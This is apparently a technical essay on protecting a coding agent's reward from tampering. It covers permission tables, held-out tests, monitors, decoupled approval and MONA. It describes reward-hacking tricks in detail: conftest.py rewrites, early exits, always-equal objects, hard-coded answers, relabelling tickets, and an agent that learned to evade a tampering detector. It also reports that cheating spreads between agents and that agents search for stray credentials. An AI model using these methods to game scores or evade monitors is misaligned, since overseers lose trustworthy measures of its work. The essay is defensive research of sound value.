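The table applies the rule to the billing service. An agent that can't write to a record may still propose changes to it, so its knowledge of the code can still be used. The scoring team maintains the reward and doesn't help run the billing service. A "job" is a program with its own credentials that does one kind of task, such as merging approved changes.

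| Item | May read | May propose a change | May approve it | May write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code | Agent, engineers, scoring job | Agent, engineers | An engineer other than the author | Merge job |
| Visible tests | Agent, engineers, scoring job | Agent, engineers | The engineer who owns the tests | Merge job |
| Held-out tests | Scoring team, scoring job | Scoring team | Another member of the scoring team | Scoring team's release job |
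| Tracker fields | Everyone | Agent, engineers, customers | A triage engineer | Tracker job |
| Alert rules | Agent, engineers | Agent, engineers | An operations engineer | Deployment job |
| Attribution data | Agent, engineers, scoring team | Agent, engineers | Scoring team | Attribution job |
| Reward code | Scoring team, scoring job | Scoring team | Another member of the scoring team | Scoring team's release job |

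The agent can read the attribution data so that it can dispute a bug it didn't cause. It can't read the held-out tests or the reward code, because knowing them would make the score easier to game. The approvers shouldn't benefit from a false record. If the triage engineers earn a bonus for a low bug count, they have the same reason as the agent to call a bug a feature request.

### One scoring run

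When the agent reports that it has finished the code for payments in yen, a control program outside the agent's container stops the container before copying its files. Otherwise, a background process that the agent left running could change the files during the copying.

The control program then copies out the agent's changes to the source code, so the agent can no longer alter what the team is about to score. It also records a hash of the copy, a short code that is computed from the files and changes if anyone alters them. It does not copy the installed packages or system settings, since these could include a doctored version of the program that runs the tests.

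A different machine, with no connection to the agent's container, builds a new container from a clean template. It applies the copied changes, restores the approved versions of the visible tests, and adds the held-out tests. One of the held-out tests bills a customer in yen, and the agent's faulty code fails it.

Scoring on a clean machine is not enough to prevent tampering if the agent's code runs inside the same program that judges it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied a scorer built on pytest, a widely used testing program for Python. Pytest runs the submitted code and also loads some of the submitted files, which allows at least three tricks. The code can end the whole program with a "success" signal before pytest records any failures. It can return an object that counts as equal to everything. The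 submission can also include a configuration file, conftest.py, that makes pytest report failed tests as passed. All three tricks would still work on a clean machine because they are part of the submission.

To find out which passes were real, Hu and colleagues built a stricter scorer that doesn't use pytest. It runs the solution in a separate process, calls the required function directly, and compares the answer with the expected one as text. A program that quits early returns no answer and fails. Because the scorer compares text, a solution can't pass by returning an object coded to equal any value. Changes to conftest.py have no effect because the scorer never loads it. However, some models still passed by writing the expected answers to the test cases into their code. Preventing that requires test cases the agent hasn't seen.

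At the end of the run, the scoring machine sends the result and the hash to a store that accepts entries only from the scoring job. The training program reads the score from that store. The agent's container has no credential for the store and no network route to it.

Downstream outcomes arrive over the following 30 days, so the scoring team needs repeated copies of the tracker, including the history of edits and who made them. If the agent's account changes a ticket from "bug" to "feature request", the scoring program keeps using "bug" until a triage engineer approves the change. Relabelling six counted bugs would then leave the billing agent's score at 952 instead of raising it to 976. If the team copies the tracker only once a night, the agent could still rewrite a new ticket before the first copy. Recording every edit as it happens avoids this.

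### The gap between visible and held-out tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests can overstate an agent's work. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for JSON, a common data format, to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately. For a database, they might check sorting into groups and joining two tables in separate queries. The held-out tests combined the features, which the written specification also required. A reference solution passed both sets, so the tasks were possible. The researchers defined the gap as

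gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. With Claude Code, the gap between visible and held-out pass rates was still roughly 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three methods for choosing which draft to improve next. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and no held-out ones. One agent wrote 2,900 lines of code that looked up the test programs in a table instead of compiling them.

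Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. Making features work together is harder than building each one, so an agent that honestly tries and fails will also have a gap. Weaker models had larger gaps, which a lack of skill explains at least as well as cheating does. The cause matters less to a scoring team, because a score based on the visible tests would be too high either way.

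Letting the agents work longer didn't close the gap, and in several settings the largest gaps widened. An agent that keeps revising its code until the visible tests pass has more chances both to improve the code and to fit it to those tests.

The billing agent should still have some visible tests, because Zhong and colleagues found that hiding all of them made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Held-out tests can lose their value if the team trains on them. The agent never reads them, but the reward shows which versions of the code pass, and over thousands of attempts at the same task, training can fit the code to the hidden cases. A single pass or fail per attempt reveals less than a separate result for each test. The scoring team can also keep another set of tests that never affects the reward and compare results on the two sets. Zhao and colleagues used their held-out tests only for evaluation,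 so their experiment doesn't show how quickly such tests lose their value when used in training.

### What hardening and monitoring achieved at Qwen

*The Verification Horizon* reports tampering by agents in a training environment that the Qwen Team had already hardened. The team had removed later commits from the projects' histories, because they could contain the answer, and had cut off the network for tasks that didn't need it. The automated reviewer flagged tampering with the test oracle in 3.69% of attempts and with the evaluation machinery in 8.25%, and attempts in both groups passed less often than average. The team concludes that hardening reduced the advantage of several known tricks. That is plausible, but the team doesn't give the same figures for an environment without hardening. The two measures it names also stop answers from leaking but don't protect the tests from edits.

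Some of the flagged behaviour may be harmless. In one example of oracle tampering, the agent wrote a new test file in the project's test folder after noting an instruction about leaving the tests alone. In an example of harness tampering, the agent planned to skip a test on versions of a library where the feature couldn't work. The team acknowledges that such a change can be legitimate.

Tampering was also less common than writing code to suit the visible tests, which restoring the original tests doesn't prevent. The reviewer flagged such code in 30% of attempts, and those attempts passed 51.62% of the time, compared with 59.99% overall.

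In the paper, the share of attempts that passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, averaged over three versions of SWE-bench. The introduction attributes the improvement to a behaviour monitor and a quality judge, which is a model that removes training tasks with unclear instructions or tests that don't match them. But the table with these figures compares a model trained with the monitor to one trained without it, so the quality judge doesn't explain the fall. In a separate experiment, training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of the three benchmarks and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

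The monitor reads the agent's commands, network requests and edits, and reduces the reward when it detects a forbidden pattern. The patterns the team describes include searching for the original pull request, opening the published fix and looking up particular commit identifiers. These are all ways to find an existing answer, and none involves editing a test. The team added patterns during training, so the final list may have covered some tampering. But based on the published description, the fall was mainly in copied answers, so it isn't evidence that the monitor stopped agents from tampering with tests.

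With the monitor, the rate of unflagged passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%, while the total pass rate, which includes flagged passes, fell from 68.79% to 61.09%. A team that looked only at the total would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse.

The monitor that shaped the training also produced these measurements. If the agent learned to find answers in a way the monitor didn't recognise, those passes would count as clean. The team reduced this risk by having another model inspect samples of the agent's work for new shortcuts after each stage of training. Independent judges with a list of patterns that wasn't used in training would have given a stronger test.

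### Letting the agent propose changes

An agent working on a live project sometimes has a legitimate reason to change a test, such as when a billing service starts to require a currency on every invoice. If the scoring program restores the old tests, correct code fails them. The agent should be able to propose the test edit in its pull request, and the scoring program should treat the result as unknown until the owner of the tests accepts or rejects the edit.

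GitHub's branch protection can enforce most of the "approve" column for files in the repository. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a project can require a set number of approvals before a merge. It can also require approval of the latest version from someone other than the last person to push, and can cancel earlier approvals when the code changes. These settings keep an agent from getting approval for a harmless edit and then adding a harmful one.

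Teams can also choose who must approve changes to particular files. GitHub's *About code owners* describes a file named CODEOWNERS that lists the people or teams responsible for each part of a repository. If the project requires their review, one of the owners of a listed path must approve any change to it. The billing team could make a test engineer the owner of the test folder and an operations engineer the owner of the alert rules.

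This arrangement has several gaps by default:

- Anyone with Write access can edit CODEOWNERS, so GitHub recommends giving that file an owner too. An agent can't change the owners for the pull request it is working on, because GitHub reads them from the branch that the change would enter.
- When two lines in CODEOWNERS match the same file, the later one applies. A later line that names no owner lets anyone with Write access approve changes to that file.
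- Any person or program with Write access can mark a required check as passed, unless the project specifies which app must report it. GitHub also accepts a skipped check.
- The rules don't apply to administrators unless the project says so. An agent with administrator rights can also switch the rules off, as one did in the merge described earlier.

Some coding agent products have tighter limits. Copilot cloud agent can't approve or merge pull requests, or mark its own as ready for review. GitHub also doesn't let the person who asked for the work approve it. The agent's commits are digitally signed and link to the session log, which makes it harder to falsify who wrote them.

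By default, GitHub's agentic workflows block changes to the files that list a project's dependencies, the agent's instruction files, and the folder that holds the automated workflows and often CODEOWNERS. They don't protect ordinary test files or conftest.py, which can make pytest report false passes. A team can restrict the agent to a fixed set of files, but if that set leaves out the tests, the agent can't propose honest corrections to them. Requiring code owners' approval suits tests better, because the agent can submit an edit but it can't be merged until the owner approves it.

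According to GitHub, the workflows' separate job carries out permitted requests automatically, so the team has to add the approval step for tickets itself. It could allow the agent to add only one label, such as "possible feature request", and have the scoring program ignore that label. A triage engineer who agrees would change the ticket's type. The team can also let the agent close only tickets with a certain label, such as one that marks tickets opened by other programs. It would then have to prevent the agent from adding that label, or the agent could put it on a customer's ticket and close the ticket.

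These approvals take people's time. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 37% of the agents' fixes changed a test file. At that rate, the test owner would have to review test edits in 37 of the billing agent's 100 changes. The team could save time by reviewing only edits to existing tests and accepting new test files without review. A new file can't hide a fault that the old tests catch unless it is a configuration file like conftest.py.

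### Credentials that reach too far

The permission table doesn't help if the agent's credential covers several rows. For example, the Claude app for GitHub requires permission to read and write a repository's files, issues and pull requests, according to Anthropic's *GitHub Actions*. Branch protection can stop an agent with these permissions from merging its own code, but it doesn't stop the agent from editing tickets. In GitHub's agentic workflows, the agent doesn't need write access, but a team can still grant it. GitHub treats direct write permission as a separate trust boundary.

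An agent may also find credentials that nobody meant to give it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how an agent that can run commands could search configuration files, login keys, information about running programs, and workflow logs for passwords and tokens. GitHub is mainly worried about attackers misleading agents with hidden instructions, but an agent looking for a way to raise its score could search the same places. As a precaution, GitHub runs the agent in its own container behind a firewall and routes the agent's requests to tools and language models through separate programs.

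In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A team shouldn't assume that an agent will ignore a scorer just because it is on another system.

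The team can check the separation before training starts. A tester works from inside the agent's container, using every credential they can find, and tries to alter a held-out test, a tracker field, an alert rule, an attribution record and the reward code. Any attempt that succeeds shows where the permissions differ from the table. The team has to repeat this check whenever someone connects a new tool.

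### Reviewers that are copies of the agent

Agents can write more code than people have time to read, so teams will be tempted to let another agent approve it, often a copy of the same model. Giving the copy its own account satisfies the permission table, but the copy will probably miss the same problems. Suppose two reviewers each miss one harmful test edit in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one edit in 100 gets past both, but if the second reviewer is a copy that makes exactly the same mistakes, one in ten still does.

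Hu and colleagues found that cheating can also spread from one agent to another through shared work. They gave small open models documents about how the testing environment works, then trained them on programming-contest problems with the leaky pytest scorer. The models learned to cheat. The researchers then took solutions from two of these models and showed them to other models that hadn't been through this training, presenting them as a teammate's work on other problems. All the solutions shown had passed the leaky scorer.

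One of the two cheating models mostly used the conftest.py trick. After seeing ten of its examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9% of its own solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The other cheating model mostly ended the program early, and no model copied that trick in more than 28.0% of its solutions. Hu and colleagues think the conftest.py trick spread more because the file looks like an ordinary part of testing, while a command to quit has no obvious connection to the problem.

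GPT-5.5 cheated at a low rate on its first attempts, but when the researchers showed it the error messages from its failed solutions and let it try again, it cheated on 24.9% of the problems it had failed. A test that measured only first attempts would have missed this increase.

In another experiment, each model's passing solutions became the examples for a fresh copy of the same model, forming a chain in which the original cheat was no longer involved. On hard problems, cheating continued in several of these chains. It increased among copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the comments justifying the trick became more common and more persuasive.

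The paper gives a condition for this growth. Let k be the number of examples that each copy sees, θ the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and u the chance that it solves a problem without cheating when none is. If only a small share x of the examples are cheats, a copy has a chance of about kx of seeing one. Each attempt then adds about kxθ cheats and u honest solutions to the next set of examples. The share of cheats is therefore multiplied each time by

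R = kθ / u

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying a cheat, cheating spreads if the model honestly solves fewer than half of the problems, which is one reason hard problems are riskier. A scorer that the trick can't fool should also slow the spread, because only solutions that passed became examples.

Cheating also spread through shared memory and written plans. When the model that favoured conftest.py wrote the plans and revised them after each failure, Llama 3.3 70B cheated on 40.9% of the problems and Claude Opus 5 on 2.0%. When an honest model wrote the plans, no model cheated on more than about 1%. In another test, several models that assigned tasks to other agents saw the cheating coder's record of passes and then chose it more often than an honest version of it.

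The cheating models were deliberately prepared for these experiments, and models given only the documents or only the training spread almost no cheating. The results therefore show how cheating could spread through a team of agents, but not how often ordinary agents would start it. The experiments measured whether coders copied the cheating, not whether a reviewer becomes more lenient after reading a cheating agent's notes. A cautious team would still keep those notes away from the reviewer.

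Hu and colleagues asked each coder to check whether its own solution solved the problem or bypassed the scorer. This reduced cheating by every coder, but most still submitted some cheats. A separate model acting as a gatekeeper blocked most cheats, but most gatekeepers let more through if they knew that the solution had passed the leaky scorer. A reviewer should therefore judge a change before seeing its test results.

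Even the gatekeepers that let through few or no cheats rejected some genuine solutions. If the billing agent got no points for changes that a gatekeeper refused, it would lose 10 points each time the gatekeeper wrongly refused one. A person should check disputed refusals before they affect the score.

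## Decoupled feedback as a remedy for tampering

Restricting permissions leaves at least two ways to tamper. The billing agent writes the code that reports errors, and it may find a credential that nobody meant to give it. Decoupled feedback is meant to keep training the agent toward the intended behavior even when some scores are false. The agent carries out one action and receives a score for another, chosen independently, so the executed action can't selectively raise its own score.

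### The corrupt-feedback model

Standard reinforcement learning theory assumes that the agent always receives the true reward. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, replaced this assumption with a model in which the agent can influence its own feedback. At each step the world is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, which moves the world to a new state s′, and submits a query k, the thing it wants feedback on. In ordinary training, the query is the action it has just taken. The feedback then passes through two functions:

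- The feedback function δ gives the true feedback, d = δ(s, k).
- The corruption function c turns it into the observed feedback, d̃ = c(s′, k, d), which is all that the training algorithm receives.

In the billing example, the state includes the code, the tracker and the alert rules. If the agent relabels the yen ticket as a feature request, the new state contains a false label, and a scoring program that reads the label returns 0 instead of the true −4. The corruption function depends on the new state, so the agent can affect its score through anything it changes in the world.

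Kumar and colleagues also keep the true reward, which defines the task, separate from the feedback. Researchers use the true reward only to evaluate the agent. In a simulation, they can calculate it and compare it with what the agent observed. A software company has no true reward figure for its billing service, so it can't measure the corruption directly.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

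*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that no training method can cope with every possible corruption function. An agent's regret is the true reward it misses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and any reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any agent could have.

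The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption function is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards. For example, a closed ticket might mean a repaired fault in one world and a hidden fault in the other. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both.

Over t steps, the agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. Let M be the most that any policy can earn in the first world, m the least, and G what this agent earns. Its regret there is M − G. In the mirror world, the best policy earns t − m and the agent earns t − G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the agent does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. If M is 9, m is 1 and the agent earns 8 in the first world, its regret is 1 there and 7 in the mirror world.

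This is a worst-case result, so training on a real bug tracker may still work, but any guarantee against tampering has to assume something about which corruptions can occur. Everitt and colleagues assumed that only a limited number of states are corrupt. They showed that even then, an agent that tries to allow for the corruption can do almost as badly as possible if it learns about each state only by visiting it. Agents did better with feedback about states other than the one they were in, which they call decoupled reinforcement learning.

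### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the judge is rating. In symbols, c(s′, k, d) = d + b, where the bonus b depends on the new state s′ but not on the query k.

Their method uses approval, a judge's rating of how good an action is, taking its later consequences into account. Since the rating already covers the consequences, the training algorithm ignores all later scores. One training step works as follows:

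1. The agent's policy π, which gives the probability of each possible action, picks an action a. The agent executes it.
2. The policy independently picks a second action k. The agent doesn't execute it but submits it to the judge. (By chance, k may be the same as a.)
3. The judge rates k. The agent receives the observed rating d̃, which includes any bonus that executing a has produced.
4. The algorithm updates the model's parameters θ using only the judged action: θ ← θ + α × d̃ × ∇ log π(k | s).

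The term ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make k more likely, and α sets the size of the step. In ordinary training, a and k are the same action, so an action that inflates the score becomes more likely. In the decoupled version, the inflated score reinforces whichever action the judge happened to be rating.

The bonus therefore cancels out on average. The expected update, leaving out α, is

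E[(δ(s, k) + b) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[b] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term can be written as a product because b depends on the executed action, which the policy sampled independently of k. The second factor is zero because averaging ∇ log π(k | s) over all the actions gives the sum of the changes in their probabilities, and these changes cancel since the probabilities always add up to one. This leaves the update that the agent would have received without tampering.

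Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval with a simpler safeguard, in which a human judge rates every action before the agent executes it. An action can't corrupt a rating that the judge has already given. But the agent has to wait for each rating, while decoupled approval allows the judge to work later.

### A worked example

Suppose the billing agent receives a report of the yen error. Fixing the bug deserves a score of 1 and suppressing the report deserves 0, but carrying out the suppression adds 3 to whatever score comes next. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for fixing and 3 for suppressing, so training favours suppression.

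The table shows decoupled training when the agent is equally likely to pick the fix or the suppression. The last column shows how far each score moves the model towards fixing. At equal probabilities, this is half the score when the judge rated the fix and minus half when it rated the suppression.

| Executed action | Judged action | Observed score | Push towards fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | Fix | 1 | +0.5 |
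| Fix | Suppress | 0 | 0 |
| Suppress | Fix | 4 | +2 |
| Suppress | Suppress | 3 | −1.5 |

A judged fix scores 2.5 on average and a judged suppression 1.5. The difference of 1 and the average push of +0.25 are both the same as they would be without the tampering bonus. Ordinary training uses only the first and last rows, and its average push is −0.5.

Individual updates can still go the wrong way, as the last row shows, and a larger bonus makes them noisier. With a bonus of 300 instead of 3, the last two pushes would be +150.5 and −150. The average would still be +0.25, but the algorithm would need far more samples to find it.

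The protection fails if the bonus is larger when the judged action is suppression. The agent might, for example, rewrite the triage guidelines that the judge follows so that complaints about currencies count as feature requests, which raises the judge's rating of suppression but not of a fix. A judged fix then always scores 1, while a judged suppression scores 3p on average, where p is the probability that the agent executes the suppression. Suppression scores higher once p exceeds 1/3, so training raises p if it starts above that threshold and lowers it if it starts below. With a bonus of 30, the threshold drops to 1/30.

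Uesato and colleagues call these "self-aggrandizing actions" and concede that many real settings will violate their assumption. They suspect that decoupling still works if the agent is unlikely enough to choose such an action, but they haven't proved it.

Even rare tampering may cause problems with a coding agent, because an edited guideline stays edited until someone restores it. Suppose the agent rewrites the guidelines in only 1% of its changes, but each rewrite lasts for 50 changes. About 39% of judgments would then use a false guideline (1 − 0.99^50). The average bonus for suppression would be about 1.2 points, more than the 1 point that a fix earns. A bonus that raises all scores equally doesn't cause this problem, however long it lasts, because it cancels at every step.

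The proof also requires the two actions to be independent at each update, and pooling data from different versions of the agent can break that independence. Suppose an early version executes the suppression 10% of the time and a later version 90%, and the bonus again applies to every score. Fixing scores 1.3 and suppressing 0.3 for the early version, and 3.7 and 2.7 for the later one, so fixing leads by 1 point within each version. But if the team averages the same number of judgments from each version, suppressing scores 2.46 and fixing only 1.54, because most of the judged suppressions come from the later version, whose scores are inflated more.

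Uesato and colleagues encountered this problem in Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of each action's score. They tested it on a small example in which tampering added 10 to any rating. With ordinary approval, the agent did not learn to prefer the right action consistently in any of 100 runs, and with decoupled approval it did so in only 15. When they gave more weight to judgments of actions that the current policy rarely picks, decoupled approval succeeded in 98 runs. The policy-gradient method described above, which needs no such correction, succeeded in 95.

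### The REALab experiments

REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world in which the agent's feedback is a score, represented by the distance along one axis between two blocks on the floor. The agent can change its score by pushing or throwing a block. Moving one block corrupts only the next score, while moving the other corrupts every score that follows.

In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

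| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Trained on the true reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

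The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was probably accidental. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate. However, most of the improvement over standard training came from switching to approval and ignoring later scores, before decoupling was added. Agents trained on ordinary approval didn't look for the blocks, but they tampered when they came across one while collecting apples. Decoupling removed most of this tampering. The drop from 18% to 6% is larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was up to three percentage points, but the difference in reward between the two methods is too small to mean much.

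The researchers also tried to detect and penalise tampering. They trained a neural network on labelled examples and tested it on a standard agent it hadn't seen, where it caught every episode with tampering. Then they trained an agent with a penalty that grew with the detector's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode whenever that probability was above 50%. The agent eventually learned to go back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. In 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. A detector's accuracy on existing agents is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform once an agent is trained against it.

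The judge in these experiments was unusually good because it was a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the results don't show what happens when a judge overlooks faults. It wasn't trained to punish tampering, though, which makes the low tampering rates more impressive. The experiments date from 2020 and involved no language models. The agent moved blocks around a room, so it had far fewer ways to influence the judge than an agent that writes code and explains it.

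### Decoupling code review

To use decoupled approval on the billing service, the training team could have the agent write two patches for each task in separate sessions, twice as many as the service needs. The team merges one after the usual checks. The judge rates the other, which never reaches customers, and the algorithm updates the model on that rating alone.

An agent takes many actions while writing a patch. If it can edit the tracker or the judge's guidelines in the session that produces the judged patch, it can raise its score before the judge sees the work. At least that session has to run in a container that can't write to anything the judge relies on. Decoupling is therefore an addition to separate permissions, not a replacement for them.

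An easier arrangement is to have the judge rate the patch that the team intends to merge, before the merge. Nothing the patch does in production can then change its rating. Code review already happens at this point, so the team would only need to make the score final then and ignore later outcomes.

Both arrangements give up the information that downstream outcomes would have supplied. The judge has to notice from the code alone that yen amounts come out 100 times too high. If the judge misses it, no later complaint will correct the score. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that decoupling makes the judge's task even harder, because the judge has to imagine the consequences of an action that nobody took.

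The better choice depends on how well the judge reads code and how much the agent would otherwise hide. Honest records led to penalties for 12 of the billing agent's 20 faults, and relabelling half of them reduced that to six. A judge who spots eight faults in advance catches fewer than the honest records do but more than the falsified ones. (This leaves aside sound patches that the judge wrongly marks down.)

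Neither arrangement stops the agent from misleading the judge in the patch itself. A comment such as "the processor expects all amounts in hundredths" could persuade a judge who doesn't check the documentation. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, a reviewing model accepted "backward compatibility" as the reason for code that broke the specification. The proof doesn't cover such a comment because it raises only the rating of the patch that contains it.

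The team can recover some of the lost information by training the judge on the outcomes of other people's changes, which the agent had no chance to falsify. A judge that has seen earlier currency bugs is more likely to recognise the next one. Training on the outcomes of the agent's own changes is riskier, because if the agent has hidden some of its failures, the judge would learn to approve the kind of code that caused them. The team could avoid this by using evidence from sources the agent can't write to.

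### MONA

The REALab agents tampered much less once training ignored later scores. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a method around this effect. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the sum of all the rewards that follow. MONA adjusts it to increase only

immediate reward + approval

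where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes the estimate without seeing what the action led to. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA scores the action that the agent actually took.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, which takes at least two actions to work. For example, the billing agent could raise an alert's threshold on Monday and merge careless code on Tuesday. Under ordinary training, Tuesday's good score also reinforces Monday's edit. MONA instead rewards Monday's edit only according to the overseer's opinion of raising the threshold, so the agent has no reason to prepare for Tuesday unless the overseer approves of the preparation.

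The coding experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash on short Python problems. The model first wrote ten tests, and another model scored each for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. It then wrote a solution and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the solution passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all expected the same output, and then code that did little more than pass them. It received a high training reward but did poorly on held-out tests. The MONA model also tried this strategy during training but didn't learn it. Its training reward was lower, but it did better on the held-out tests.

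The setup was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already so good at these problems that training would not have improved it, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer. They believe this affected the training in subtle ways.

Another experiment tested sensor tampering on a small grid where the agent should push one block into a hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a block going in. An agent that first parks a block in front of the camera can push in two blocks and score twice. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range of lookahead where they did it well without blocking the camera.

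MONA stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in a third setting, using a variation they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A language model rewrites loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the correct decision perfectly. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality by describing the same finances more sceptically for English applicants than for Welsh ones. MONA prevented this. But when the researchers had a frozen copy of a model make the decision and based the approval on that decision's score, the hints came back, because the frozen model responded to them.

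A software team could make the same mistake by approving each patch according to how many bugs the tracker showed after a simulated month. The problem also arises with human forecasters, because someone asked to predict how many bugs the tracker will list would have reason to give a high rating to a patch that hides failures. The team should instead ask how many customers will get a wrong invoice.

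### What MONA costs and leaves open

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. They prove that MONA finds the best policy if the overseer's approval predicts later rewards perfectly, so how much performance is lost depends on the overseer's foresight. The billing agent might replace scattered currency code with a single table that prevents errors six months later. If the overseer sees only a large and risky change, training will discourage it.

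Because of this drawback, the researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems. They advise more monitoring first and expect MONA to become useful when agents can hide their misbehaviour from monitors.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding experiment, the model could still have written code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The designer decides what counts as a single step. If a team scores a whole pull request at once, an agent can raise the threshold and merge careless code in the same step, and MONA does not separate the two actions. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. For a coding agent, that could mean rating each edit to a test or an alert separately. An engineer would need a lot of time to give such frequent ratings, and a model that gave them could be fooled.

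Ignoring later rewards in training doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent, either. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a model might learn to plan ahead on its own. A model that already tends to tamper over several steps may keep doing so, since MONA only stops the training from rewarding that tampering.

A follow-up paper, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), tested whether a learned judge could replace the accurate approval used in the grid experiment. In the original project's published data for neural-network agents, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases. MONA led to none, and its agent completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. The best resulting agent never blocked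 the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

Heath attributes that agent's poor performance to too little training, since it had 1,536 training steps compared with about a million in the original experiments. The agent had barely learned to push a block and had little chance to learn to tamper, so the fact that it didn't tamper is weak evidence that a learned judge is safe.

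## Independent reports of how the software performed

Decoupled approval never penalizes the agent for a fault that the judge misses. A team that wants to keep learning from real failures needs independent outcome reports, meaning evidence from a source the agent can't write to about how the software performed.

### Where a hidden fault can still show up

The table lists five such sources for the billing service. The delays are rough and vary between companies.

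| Source | What it detects | Usual delay | How the agent could still influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Faults that customers notice and bother to report | Hours to weeks | Making the contact form hard to find, or showing a message that explains the fault away |
| Crash reports from users' devices | Crashes and freezes in the app | Minutes to days | Catching the error so that the app carries on in a broken state |
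| Probes run from outside | Failures in the transactions that the probe tries | Minutes | Recognising the probe and treating it correctly |
| Payment reconciliation | Differences between what customers owed and what the processor collected | A day to a month | Supplying the figure for what customers owed |
| Sampled human audits | Any fault that an engineer can find in the sampled changes | Days to weeks | Writing misleading comments and documentation |

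Only some of these sources would reveal the yen error. Support staff would hear about it when a customer in Japan reads a card statement and complains. Crash reports would not show it, because nothing crashes. A probe would catch it within minutes, but only if it pays in yen and checks the amount.

Reconciliation should catch the error overnight if the team compares the right figures. The billing code requests 500,000 yen and the processor collects 500,000 yen, so comparing those two amounts won't reveal the error. The amount owed has to come from a source the agent's code hasn't touched, such as the order or the price list.

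The agent can influence all five sources without any access to them, because it writes the product they observe. If a probe uses the same card every five minutes, the agent can special-case it as easily as a visible test, so the team should vary the accounts, amounts and currencies.

### Comparing two lists of faults

An independent source also helps estimate how many faults nobody has recorded. Biologists estimate the size of wild animal populations by tagging some animals, releasing them, and checking what share of a second catch is tagged. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of faults in a large codebase.

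Suppose that in a product larger than the billing service, the tracker lists 40 faults and the support desk knows of 30. Twelve faults appear on both lists. The tracker therefore covers 12 of the 30 support-desk faults, or 40%. If it also covers 40% of all faults, there are 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 of them. In general,

estimated total = (faults in the tracker × faults at the support desk) ÷ faults in both

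The two lists together name 58 different faults, so on this estimate another 42 are on neither.

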